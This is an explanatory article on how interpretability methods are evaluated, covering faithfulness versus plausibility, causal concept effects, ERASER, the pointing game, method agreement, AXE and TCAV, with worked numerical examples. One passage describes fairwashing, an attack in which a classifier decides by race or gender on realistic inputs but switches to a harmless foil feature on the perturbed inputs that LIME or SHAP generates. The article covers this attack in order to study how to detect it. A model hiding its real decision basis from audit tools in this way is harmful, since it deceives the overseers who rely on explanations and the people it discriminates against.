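# Evaluating interpretability methods without a causal basis or with synthetic counterfactuals, and where such evaluations fall short

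## How an explanation is scored, and the causal terms needed

Interpretability researchers try to find out why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. They have hundreds of methods, some of which highlight words in the input, some of which quantify the influence of a topic or tone, and some of which describe what individual components inside the model respond to. An evaluation of such a method tests whether its explanations are true of the model.

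Explanations are hard to test because, according to the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, real-world data provide no ground truth for them and simulated data provide only an approximation of it. Many researchers therefore compare explanations with something that wasn't obtained by experimenting on the model, such as human annotations or a correlation in the data. Others experiment on the model with artificial inputs, made by deleting words, filling in templates or swapping names. Both groups tend to report an average over many examples, which can be good even when the method gets individual examples wrong.

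### One review and one classifier

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), a benchmark built on restaurant reviews, gives a toy example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The review praises the food and ambiance, criticises the service and does not mention the noise level. Its overall rating is four stars out of five. Suppose a classifier reads the text and also predicts four stars.

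The classifier is the explained model, meaning the model whose behaviour an explanation describes. An explanation method is a procedure that outputs which inputs, concepts or internal parts led the classifier to predict four stars. It might score each word or each concept, where a concept is a property of the text that people can name, such as the quality of the food. Word and concept scores give different information even in a sentence this short, because "excellent" applies to both the lobster and the decor, so a high score for that word cannot separate food from ambiance. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) favours concepts for people who are not developers, and one reason is that word scores become tiring to read in long texts.

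Suppose the method outputs "good food raised the rating, bad service lowered it". This explanation is plausible, meaning it agrees with what people think should drive a rating. It may still be false of this classifier, which could have learned from its training data that short reviews containing "but" usually get four stars. An explanation is faithful only if it agrees with what drives the model's output.

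Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. They concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell how the model reasons would not need the explanation. Tests should not rely on labels from human annotators either, because those labels reflect expectations about what the model should do, and a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes.

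Useful explanations can be unfaithful too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect the model's reasoning.

They also expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because explanations lose information by simplifying, and they asked for a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no judgment. The field has not agreed on such a measure. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) found no formal definition of faithfulness that everyone accepted. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, since researchers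 assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions vary with the task and the model.

### The four parts of an evaluation

Whatever the proxy, an evaluation has the same four parts: the explained model, the explanation, a reference, and a comparison. The reference is the value or annotation against which the evaluation scores the explanation. The comparison is some measure of distance or agreement between them, followed in most cases by an average:

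score = average over examples of distance(reference, explanation)

An explanation of the lobster review might attribute two stars of the predicted rating to the food. To score this explanation, an evaluator might use as a reference the words an annotator underlined, the output of a second explanation method, the change in the predicted rating after deleting "lobster", or the change after rewriting the review so that the lobster is terrible. The same explanation could score well against one of these references and badly against another. A score based on an annotator's underlining measures plausibility, no matter how carefully it is calculated.

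Rewriting a review can change people's ratings and the classifier's prediction by different amounts, and an evaluation of faithfulness needs the change in the prediction. In the toy example from CEBaB, the rating people give falls from four stars to two when the rewritten review calls the lobster terrible. The classifier's prediction might fall by three stars or not at all.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

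The easy way to estimate how much food quality affects the classifier's rating is to collect reviews that praise the food and reviews that criticise it, run the classifier on both groups, and subtract one mean rating from the other. This is observation, because the evaluator uses the reviews as written.

Well-run restaurants tend to have both good cooks and polite waiters, so reviews that praise the food often praise the service too. When we compare the piles, we therefore attribute some of the service's effect to the food. The quality of the management is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. An intervention avoids this problem by setting a variable to a chosen value from outside. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(C = c) means that concept C is set to the value c, regardless of the value it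 would otherwise have had.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes an image training set in which cars and bicycles appear together with a correlation of 0.8, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Removing the cars from an image hardly changes the classifier's output for "bicycle". Many interpretability methods would still give "car" as an explanation, because they pick up the correlation.

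Pearl's framework also ranks causal questions on a ladder, from association through intervention to counterfactuals, and each rung needs its own kind of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the ladder to interpretability and finds a recurring mismatch: researchers gather associational evidence and report it in the language of the higher rungs. For example, some pattern inside a language model may predict whether the model will refuse a request. That is an association. Whether changing the pattern would change the refusal is a different question, and only an intervention on the pattern bears on it. (Even then the evidence may not single out one answer.)

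Gat and colleagues formalize the worry about correlations in a theorem. They call a method order-faithful if it ranks one concept's influence above another's exactly when its true effect is larger, which is a weaker requirement than estimating the sizes correctly. The theorem shows that methods using only observed data can fail this requirement. The proof adds a hidden confounder to a process that generates texts, so that the order of two effects reverses for some new model while the method's explanations stay the same. The same ranking cannot be correct in both cases. This is an existence result, so it doesn't establish how often such reversals happen with real texts. The theorem also shows that methods that approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, but the proof assumes that the approximations give, in expectation, the same prediction as the intervention, which may not hold for crude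 edits.

A counterfactual is the input as it would have been if one concept had differed and everything that concept doesn't affect had stayed the same. Before writing one, someone has to decide what the concept affects. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, consider changing a text from American to British English. "Colors" must become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the writer's country influences only the spelling or also the subject. Similarly, if a restaurant review is changed so that the lobster was terrible, the diner might also have been harsher about the waiter.

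### Average and individual effects

With these terms in place, an effect is a difference between two outputs of the explained model. Write f(X) for the output on an input X. The average effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where E stands for the mean over the population of inputs. Goyal and colleagues introduced the name, short for causal concept effect; elsewhere in statistics the same quantity is the average treatment effect. Abraham and colleagues added a version for a single input x, the individual causal concept effect:

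ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

Here U = u fixes the circumstances behind that one text, such as who was dining, on which evening, and what else happened. In practice, researchers estimate the individual effect by running the model on x and on its counterfactual and taking the difference between the two outputs. Each output is usually a list of probabilities, one per class, but a single predicted star rating is enough to show the arithmetic.

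Here are three invented reviews, with invented predictions for a version that praises the soup and a version that criticises it.

| Review as written | Soup praised | Soup criticised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful soup and a charming waiter." | 4.8 (as written) | 2.8 | −2.0 |
| "Wonderful soup, and we loved the music." | 4.6 (as written) | 2.1 | −2.5 |
| "Watery soup, and the waiter shouted at us." | 1.1 | 1.1 (as written) | 0.0 |

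The last column shows the individual effects of changing praise of the food to criticism. The review with the shouting waiter already criticised the food, so its change is from criticism to praise, but the effect is zero in either direction. The mean is 3.5 stars when the food is praised in all three reviews and 2.0 when it is criticised in all three, so the average effect is −1.5 stars.

Comparing only the reviews as written gives a very different answer. The two that praise the soup average 4.7 and the one that criticises it gets 1.1, a difference of −3.6. The diner who criticised the soup also had a waiter shouting at them, so this difference includes the effect of the shouting as well as that of the soup.

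### Why a model is easier to study than a patient

A drug trial could not fill in a table like that one, because each patient either takes the drug or does not, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, after a 1986 paper by Paul Holland. Assigning the drug at random lets researchers estimate its average effect, because any other differences between the two groups are then due to chance, but it does not show what the drug did for any particular patient.

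Researchers can run a classifier on both versions of a review, and running it on one does not change its output on the other. Feder and colleagues' survey describes the predictor itself as the causal system under study. For images, Goyal and colleagues similarly separate the step from image to output, which researchers can inspect because they have the model, from the step from concepts to image, which depends on real-world processes that nobody has fully modelled.

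The second version of the input is hard to obtain. Gat and colleagues point out that exact counterfactuals require the complete process that generated the text, which is unavailable for real reviews. Even a fluent writer can struggle to write the second version. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping "everything else" constant, and it is hard to say what would count as success. Researchers can get exact counterfactuals by writing the generating process themselves, as Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) do in *LIBERTy*, but the texts are then synthetic.

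A bad second version is easy to miss because the classifier still outputs a rating for it. Deleting "lobster" from the toy review, for example, leaves "Excellent and decor, but rude waiter." The difference between the two ratings then combines the effect of removing the lobster with the effect of the broken grammar, and the two can't be separated from that number alone.

### The critique of 2022

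Abraham and colleagues write in the related-work section of CEBaB that most earlier comparisons of explanation methods only correlated one method's performance with that of others, without any ground truth. For this claim they cite ERASER by DeYoung and colleagues, *Evaluating Explainable AI* by Hase and Bansal, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by Hooker and colleagues, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* by Samek and colleagues.

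Other work did have a ground truth, but they object to how it was used. They cite the TCAV paper by Kim and colleagues for an evaluation that is not causal, and the Language Interpretability Tool by Tenney and colleagues for causal metrics that do not capture performance on individual examples. They cite the same tool again, along with *CausaLM* by Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), for relying on synthetic counterfactuals and rule-based augmentations (copies of the data edited by a fixed rule). They also consider the evaluation in the ConceptSHAP paper by Yeh and colleagues too closely tailored to one explanation method.

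The soup reviews illustrate the criticism about individual examples. A method that outputs −1.5 for every review matches the average effect exactly, but it misses the individual effects by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 stars, a mean error of 1.0. The largest error is for the diner whose rating had nothing to do with the soup.

The critique is only two sentences long and offers citations instead of argument, in a paper that introduces its own benchmark. The lack of a ground truth is a more serious charge than the use of average causal effects, because without a ground truth it is hard to say what a score means. An average causal effect is a good answer to a question about a population. Calderon and Reichart note that scientists and business decision-makers generally want explanations at that level, while a physician needs one for the patient at hand. Abraham and colleagues also favor explaining individual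 cases, and regard the most practical question as why a model gave a particular output for an actual input.

CEBaB has since faced a milder version of the criticism about synthetic counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues repeat the complaint that most evaluations rely on indirect proxies. They add that human annotators wrote CEBaB's counterfactuals, so the effects it treats as ground truth are approximations.

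## Comparing explanations with human annotations or with one another

The easiest reference to obtain is a set of labels that people have already made. For text, annotators mark rationales, the words or sentences that justify the right answer, and an evaluator checks whether an explanation picks out the same ones. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets with such rationales, including film reviews, fact-checking and reports of clinical trials. Half of the benchmark scores plausibility, which is how well explanations match the human rationales. The other half measures how much the model's output changes when the words picked out by an explanation are deleted.

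### Overlap with marked words

ERASER's main overlap score is intersection over union, the number of words that both the annotator and the explanation method selected, divided by the number that at least one of them selected. Suppose an annotator underlines "Excellent lobster and decor" in the toy review from CEBaB, and an explanation method highlights "lobster and decor, but". The two selections have three words in common and contain five different words in total, so the score is 0.6. DeYoung and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a match and combine the matches into an F1 score, which balances the share of highlights that were right against the share of marked passages that the method found. For methods that score every word instead of selecting a few, they check whether the words the annotator marked rank near the top.

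Suppose the classifier relies on the word "but", as in the earlier example. An explanation that correctly highlights "but" scores 0, while an incorrect one that highlights the annotator's phrase scores a perfect 1.

ERASER's own results include a similar case. Some of the models have two parts, one that selects a snippet and one that makes the prediction from that snippet alone. DeYoung and colleagues therefore regard these snippets as faithful by construction. One such model, trained without human rationales, classified film reviews with an F1 of 0.92, but its snippets matched the annotators' with an F1 of only 0.012. Counted word by word, the match was 0.32, so part of the problem may be that the model picked scattered words where people marked phrases. The guarantee of faithfulness also covers only the second part, because the first part reads the whole review and its choice of snippet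 is unexplained.

High overlap can be just as uninformative. Many language models compute attention weights, numbers that set how much each word contributes to an internal average, and people often read these weights as an explanation. On the clinical-trial reports, attention weights picked out the annotators' words far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014). But deleting the high-attention words affected the model's confidence no more than deleting random words. The model was poor at its task, so this may be an extreme case. Another method, LIME, edits the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. On film reviews, attention matched the annotators better than LIME did, but LIME scored better on the deletion test. On the fact-checking data, LIME did better on both, so the two kinds of score don't always conflict.

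The annotators mostly agreed, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.62 and 0.85 on the datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured it. The labels are therefore a reliable record of how people justify the answer, but they also write that an explanation matching these labels does not establish that the model relied on the same words.

Training a model to behave more sensibly doesn't ensure that explanations of it are faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested several training objectives on image classifiers in a controlled setting with a known shortcut. One objective could make classifiers more robust to changes in the shortcut and more reliant on the foreground, while lowering a perturbation-based measure of fidelity, meaning how well the explanations fitted the model. The paper concludes that neither plausibility nor robustness is enough to infer fidelity.

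### Pointing at the right object

For images, the usual annotation is a box or outline around each object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, in which an explanation method produces a heatmap for a named object, such as a bicycle, and the evaluator looks only at the heatmap's hottest point. The point counts as a hit if it falls on a bicycle or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the share of hits for each category, averaged over categories. Later works, including *There and Back Again* (2020), used the pointing game to compare methods.

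A rule that ignores the classifier can do well at this game. On one standard dataset, pointing at the centre of every photograph scored 69.5%, because photographers tend to put objects there. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an explanation method, scored 68.1% on one of the networks. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one other category in the picture, the centre rule still scored higher, by 42.6% to 41.3%. On a second dataset, which had more crowded scenes, it scored only 27.7%, lower than every explanation method.

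*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues that a method explains nothing about a model if randomising the model's weights leaves the method's output unchanged. The pointing game cannot detect such a method if its heatmaps happen to fall on objects.

Comparing heatmaps with human annotations can also penalise a correct heatmap. In two typical failures from the 2016 paper, the heatmap for "sink" lands on the faucet and the heatmap for "skis" lands on the ski poles. The paper attributes both to how often the objects appear together. But if the network does recognise sinks by their faucets, the heatmap correctly shows the network's mistake.

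### Agreement between methods

An evaluator with no annotations can compare one explanation method with another. A common measure is Kendall's τ, which is based on whether both methods rank each pair of words in the same order. For example, four words make six pairs. If the methods agree on five and disagree on one, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

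In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used Kendall's τ to compare attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word's representation, and the other was the change in output when the word is left out. In recurrent networks, which read a text in sequence, attention's average correlation on film reviews was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leaving words out. The two other measures generally correlated more strongly with each other than with attention. Jain and Wallace cautioned that they did not consider these measures "ground truth" and that it is subjective how strong the correlation should be.

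They also replaced a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and often found that the prediction hardly changed. This second test intervenes on the model, so it comes closer to testing causes. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to this test. They argued that the model learns its attention weights jointly with its other parameters, so substituting weights from outside breaks the model. They added that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. When they forced attention to be uniform on one news dataset, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, which suggests that attention contributed too little there for it to matter whether it explains the predictions.

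*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) examined the correlation test itself. It compared five newer methods with one another and found a mean τ of 0.27, excluding pairs with closely related algorithms. The mean was 0.43 for a recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. Neely and colleagues rejected the premise that agreement is a sign of quality, which would have implied that at most one of the methods came close to the truth. They argued that a ranking of words captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. If two words contradict each other, for example, it's not clear that either is more important.

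Low agreement can also result partly from comparing rankings. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) shows heatmaps that highlight roughly the same words but have an average τ of 0.01. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) points out that tiny differences in score can reorder a ranking, and recommends correlating the scores themselves.

High agreement is no more reliable, because two methods can share an error. Neely and colleagues measured a τ of 0.97 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP on one dataset, but the second method builds on the first. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on images. Both methods perturb the same patches of the image and fit a linear model to the outputs, so both could be wrong about a model that behaves oddly on perturbed images. Two gradient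 methods applied to single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. A catalogue of evaluation methods from the German research centre DFKI lists 19 papers under this kind of comparison, along with a warning by Kumar and colleagues that checking one method against another may pass on their common biases.

Developers can even train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets them control how much the methods disagree. A higher agreement score might then mean that the model has become easier to explain or that the methods now overlook the same thing, and the correlation would be the same in both cases.

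Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up study, people either relied on a rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Same predictions, different reasons

In statistics, a Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. Such sets provide a general argument against comparing explanations with a fixed reference. Suppose two classifiers both give the lobster review four stars, one because of "excellent lobster" and the other because of "but". Their correct explanations differ, while the annotator's underlining is the same for both. If the underlining matches the first classifier's reason, an explanation that wrongly attributes this reason to the second classifier gets a perfect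 score, while the correct explanation scores badly. For a similar reason, the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* warns against wanting explanations to be consistent across models that rely on different features.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this a principle called model relativism, under which a change in the model should be able to change which explanation scores best. They add that a change in the input should be able to do the same, and that a score should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

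They also apply the argument to benchmarks that use a linear model's own coefficients as the reference, but it is weaker there. Their example is a model with weights 0.7 and 0.3 on two features. Common agreement scores stay the same if the weights become 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98. The scores therefore miss differences in the size of the weights, but they don't reward a false ranking, because the first feature has the larger weight in every case.

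### AXE

Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a score for explanations of models that work on tables of data. It requires no reference explanation. For each row of the table, AXE takes the few features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the rows most similar on only those features. It then uses the model's predictions for those rows to guess its prediction for the original row. The score is the share of correct guesses. Because each row has its own explanation, the features used can differ from row to row.

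In their illustration, a model outputs 1 whenever a first feature is positive and ignores a second one. An explanation based on the first feature scores about 1.0, because rows with similar values of that feature have the same prediction. An explanation based on the second scores about 0.5, no better than chance, because rows with similar values of that feature have mixed predictions.

The main experiment tests for fairwashing, which is hiding a model's use of a protected attribute behind an innocent-looking explanation. Rawal and colleagues used an existing attack in which a model decides by race or gender on realistic inputs but switches to a harmless "foil" feature on the unrealistic inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. They built ten such set-ups from one lending and two criminal-justice datasets, and wrote explanations by hand that each named a single feature. Explanations naming the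 protected feature had AXE scores between 0.955 and 1.0, compared with 0.68 to 0.77 for the foils and 0.53 to 0.79 for other features. AXE therefore ranked the protected feature above the foils in all ten set-ups. Two metrics that perturb the inputs failed to do so in three and seven set-ups respectively, presumably because the perturbed inputs also made the model switch to the foil.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents the same scores with more emphasis on the Rashomon argument, so it is not a replication. It also makes the stronger claim that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes.

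That claim goes too far, because AXE tests only whether a feature predicts the model's output and never runs the model on a changed input. A lender's model might approve 50 of 100 applicants purely on income. If 45 of the approved applicants and 5 of the rejected ones own a home, guessing the decision from home ownership alone is right for 90 of the 100, so an explanation that names home ownership would score about 0.9. Yet giving any applicant a house, with income held fixed, would not change the model's decision. If home ownership and income coincided perfectly, AXE could not distinguish them. The foils in the fairwashing experiment were easier to reject because, judging by their scores, they predicted the outputs much less well than the protected feature did.

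In the terms of Pearl's ladder, AXE is limited to measuring an association because it stays with realistic inputs. Separating the effect of income from that of home ownership requires showing the model rich tenants and poor homeowners, and the data may contain hardly any. The perturbation scores change the inputs, but they risk measuring behaviour that never occurs in normal use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that published measures of faithfulness can give their best scores to opposite explanations of the same output, so choosing a measure involves deciding what faithfulness should mean.

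### When these references are fair

Plausibility matters for good reasons. DeYoung and colleagues note that the quality of a rationale depends on its intended use, and a clinician looking for the relevant paragraph in a long trial report may be well served by a tool that highlights what other clinicians would mark. Rawal and colleagues motivate AXE similarly, citing user studies in which useful explanations were those that helped people predict the model's behaviour. For that purpose, a feature that merely predicts the output may be good enough, as long as the correlation holds.

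If the aim is to help users, the direct test is to give them the explanations and see whether they do better. Overlap with human annotations and agreement between methods are easier to measure, but they are only substitutes for that test. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) chose tasks where attention correlates well with other measures of importance, yet their experiments with people still led them to reject attention as a way to increase trust and reliance. According to a review that Rawal and colleagues cite, only about one in seven of some 300 papers proposing explanation methods included a user study.

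Human annotations are also a fair test of faithfulness when the evaluator knows independently that the model uses the annotated features, for example because the evaluator planted them in the training data. High accuracy isn't enough to establish this, as ERASER's film-review model shows. If an explanation is already known to be faithful, a poor match with the annotations is evidence that the model relies on something people would not, which is often what a developer wants to find out.

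## Planting a known feature in the training data

Evaluators who don't know which features a model relies on can try to make it rely on one they choose by planting that feature in its training data. They might stamp a watermark on every photograph of one class, train a classifier on the altered dataset, and check whether an explanation method identifies the watermark. An early test of this kind accompanied TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), whose evaluation Abraham and colleagues called non-causal.

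### How TCAV works

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV to answer questions such as how much stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. The training data need no labels for stripes, because the user supplies the concept after training.

The user collects pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of the experiments. Each layer of the network turns a picture into a list of numbers called activations. The user trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points toward the striped side.

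The second step uses pictures of zebras. For each picture x, TCAV calculates how fast the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along the arrow. This is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) stands for the activations, h for the part of the network that turns them into a zebra score, and v for the arrow, scaled to length one. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

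Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the arrow for stripes is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradients for three zebra pictures are (2, −1), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1), the sensitivities are 1.0, 0.7 and −0.2. The score is the fraction that are positive, here two of three, or about 0.67, so a sensitivity of 0.001 would have counted as much as the 1.0.

The method produces a concept vector even from a meaningless set of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of a widely used image network, this check removed a high score for the concept "dots" in the zebra class.

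Moving the activations is an intervention of sorts, but the direction comes from comparing two sets of pictures, so it can reflect any difference between them. If most of the striped pictures show fabric, the direction may point partly towards fabric. Repeating the procedure with new random pictures doesn't fix this, because the striped pictures are still mostly of fabric.

### Cabs and cucumbers with captions

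To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They made four training sets with different amounts of noise in the captions and trained a network on each. With no noise, every picture of a cab has the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 0.3, each picture has a 30% chance of having a random word, such as "rabbit", instead.

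They tested each network on pictures without captions, because a network trained on reliable captions might still not use them. They expected accuracy to stay high if the network used the picture and fall if it depended on the caption. By this measure, the networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture at every noise level, even when the caption was always right. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was higher for the networks trained on noisier captions. The TCAV score for the picture followed the same pattern, staying high for cabs and rising with the noise for cucumbers.

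A study of saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how much each pixel matters to the output, used the same networks. Fifty people recruited online each saw maps for one network. For each class and each of two kinds of map, they looked at four pictures and rated how important the picture and the caption were on ten-point scales. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

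This comparison favours TCAV because nobody had to read the TCAV scores. The participants also had to infer how a network treats a whole class from maps of four pictures. The study is good evidence that people misread saliency maps, but it does not show how accurate the maps were.

The term "non-causal", used by Abraham and colleagues, describes the reference better than the experiment. Removing a caption is an intervention on the input, but Kim and colleagues based the reference on accuracy over a whole class instead of the change in the network's output for each picture. Suppose that removing the caption lowers the probability of "cab" from 0.95 to 0.60 in each of 100 pictures. The network still classifies all of them correctly, so accuracy without captions is 100% and the caption appears not to matter. A causal reference would give an effect of 0.35 for every picture.

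Accuracy without captions measures whether the picture is sufficient for a correct answer, but a network that can manage without the caption may still use it when there is one. A TCAV score is the share of pictures with positive sensitivity, so it isn't in the same units as accuracy, and an evaluator can only check whether the two rise and fall together across four networks. The experiment is better described as causal, but with a reference that discards most of the causal information.

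### Red and green bars

Goyal and colleagues built a simpler dataset in which they could measure causal effects exactly. Each image contains one red or green bar, and a network classifies it as horizontal or vertical. In the skewed version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars are red. To measure the effect of colour, they flipped the colour of each test bar while keeping its position and width. With enough training data, the network made the same prediction for both colours. The average causal effect of colour was therefore 0, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

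They suspected that the correlation between colour and orientation was responsible. This could happen, for example, in a layer with one neuron for orientation and one for colour, where the output for "vertical" depends only on the first, so its gradient is (1, 0). If the pictures that define "green" come from the skewed data, most of them show vertical bars. The arrow for green then leans towards vertical and might be (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 0.6 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1.0. The score would still be 1.0 if the lean were 0.01, because it depends only on the sign of the sensitivity.

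Goyal and colleagues also calculated a deliberately naive estimate called CONEXP, short for conditional expectation. It is the average causal effect without the intervention:

CONEXP = E[f(X) | C = c′] − E[f(X) | C = c]

The comparison of the unedited soup reviews was of this kind. For example, a network might output 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one. In a sample of 100 horizontal and 100 vertical bars from the skewed data, 90 of the 100 red bars are horizontal, so the network's mean output for red is 0.9. Only 10 of the 100 green bars are horizontal, so its mean output for green is 0.1. CONEXP is the difference, 0.8, even though changing a bar's colour would never change the output.

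The table adds their results for other proportions of red bars. The third column repeats the arithmetic above for a network that classifies orientation perfectly and ignores colour.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect of colour | CONEXP if colour were ignored | CONEXP measured | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.00 | 0.80 | not reported | 1.00 |
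| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When colour matched orientation almost perfectly, the network learned to use colour, with a true effect of 0.58. CONEXP was 1.00, barely above the 0.98 expected from a network that ignores colour, so it hardly distinguishes the two networks. TCAV scores aren't effect sizes, so they needn't equal the values in the second column, but a network with no colour effect should not get the same score as the network with the largest effect.

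The bars also show that planting a correlation does not guarantee that a network will use it. Goyal and colleagues found the same when they pasted an object onto photographs of one class of scene more often than the other. They chose bathrooms and showers because these are easy to confuse. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks ignored the object.

### Why TCAV scores can stay unstable

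A TCAV score can also change when someone repeats the analysis with new example pictures. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, attribute much of this to counting only signs. Using more examples makes the concept activation vector more stable, but the variance of the score may not fall at all. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved that, for common ways of computing the vector, its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples.

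To see why, suppose that a concept has no influence on the network's output for some picture. The estimated sensitivity then fluctuates around zero. With more examples the fluctuations get smaller, but about half of them are still positive, so the vote remains a coin flip. Schnoor and colleagues model the estimate as normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The probability of a positive vote is then

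P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is zero, this is one half for any N, and the variance of the vote is 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1. If μ is not zero, the vote does settle with enough examples. The instability therefore affects mainly concepts with little or no influence, where a user might most want to know whether the influence is real.

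The usual remedy is to divide the examples into batches, compute an arrow from each, and average the scores, but each arrow is then noisier because it comes from fewer examples. Schnoor and colleagues instead compute one arrow from all the examples and replace the yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), which is close to one half when the sensitivity S is weak and close to 0 or 1 when it is strong. The constant α controls how sharply the vote changes. Under the assumptions of their model, one choice of α gives a score with the same mean as the average over batches and roughly a third less variance.

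A more stable score would not have helped with the bars. In the two-neuron example, the sensitivity to green is positive for every image because the arrow leans towards vertical. In their other recommended setting, the vote estimates the probability that the influence is positive, so more examples would push the score closer to 1 and make the user more confident in the same mistake.

### Forcing the model to use the feature

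A network can ignore a planted feature, as some did with colour or captions, so evaluators can't assume that the feature is the correct explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in earlier tests. In one by Adebayo and colleagues (2020), the backgrounds of dog and bird pictures matched the class perfectly, and the evaluators treated the background as the only correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate with either the background or the animal alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal could have been right.

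They solved this by making everything except the planted feature useless for predicting the label. They randomly relabelled photographs of two similar bird species, then altered every picture with a positive label by blurring part of it, shifting its hue, changing its brightness, adding noise or stamping on a watermark. The bird no longer predicted the label, so a network could beat chance only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 were more than 95% accurate, and these must have relied almost entirely on the alteration.

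A correct heatmap should therefore place nearly all its weight on the altered region. The best of five methods was SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution across many combinations of features. It placed 69% of its weight there on average. The region covered 40% of the picture on average, so an uninformative heatmap would have scored about 40%.

The watermark's region counts as the correct answer even in pictures without a watermark, because a network can recognise the negative class by the watermark's absence. Heatmaps often highlighted this region better when the watermark was present than when it was absent, so a developer who looked only at explanations of negative predictions might not notice that the network was using watermarks.

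In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, and trained a network with attention. The network was over 97% accurate, but only 8.6% of its attention fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Over eleven training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention. One possible reason is that this network reads the text in both directions before computing attention, so information about an article can spread to the words around it. High attention on a neighbouring word might then accurately show where the network found the information, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of that word's importance.

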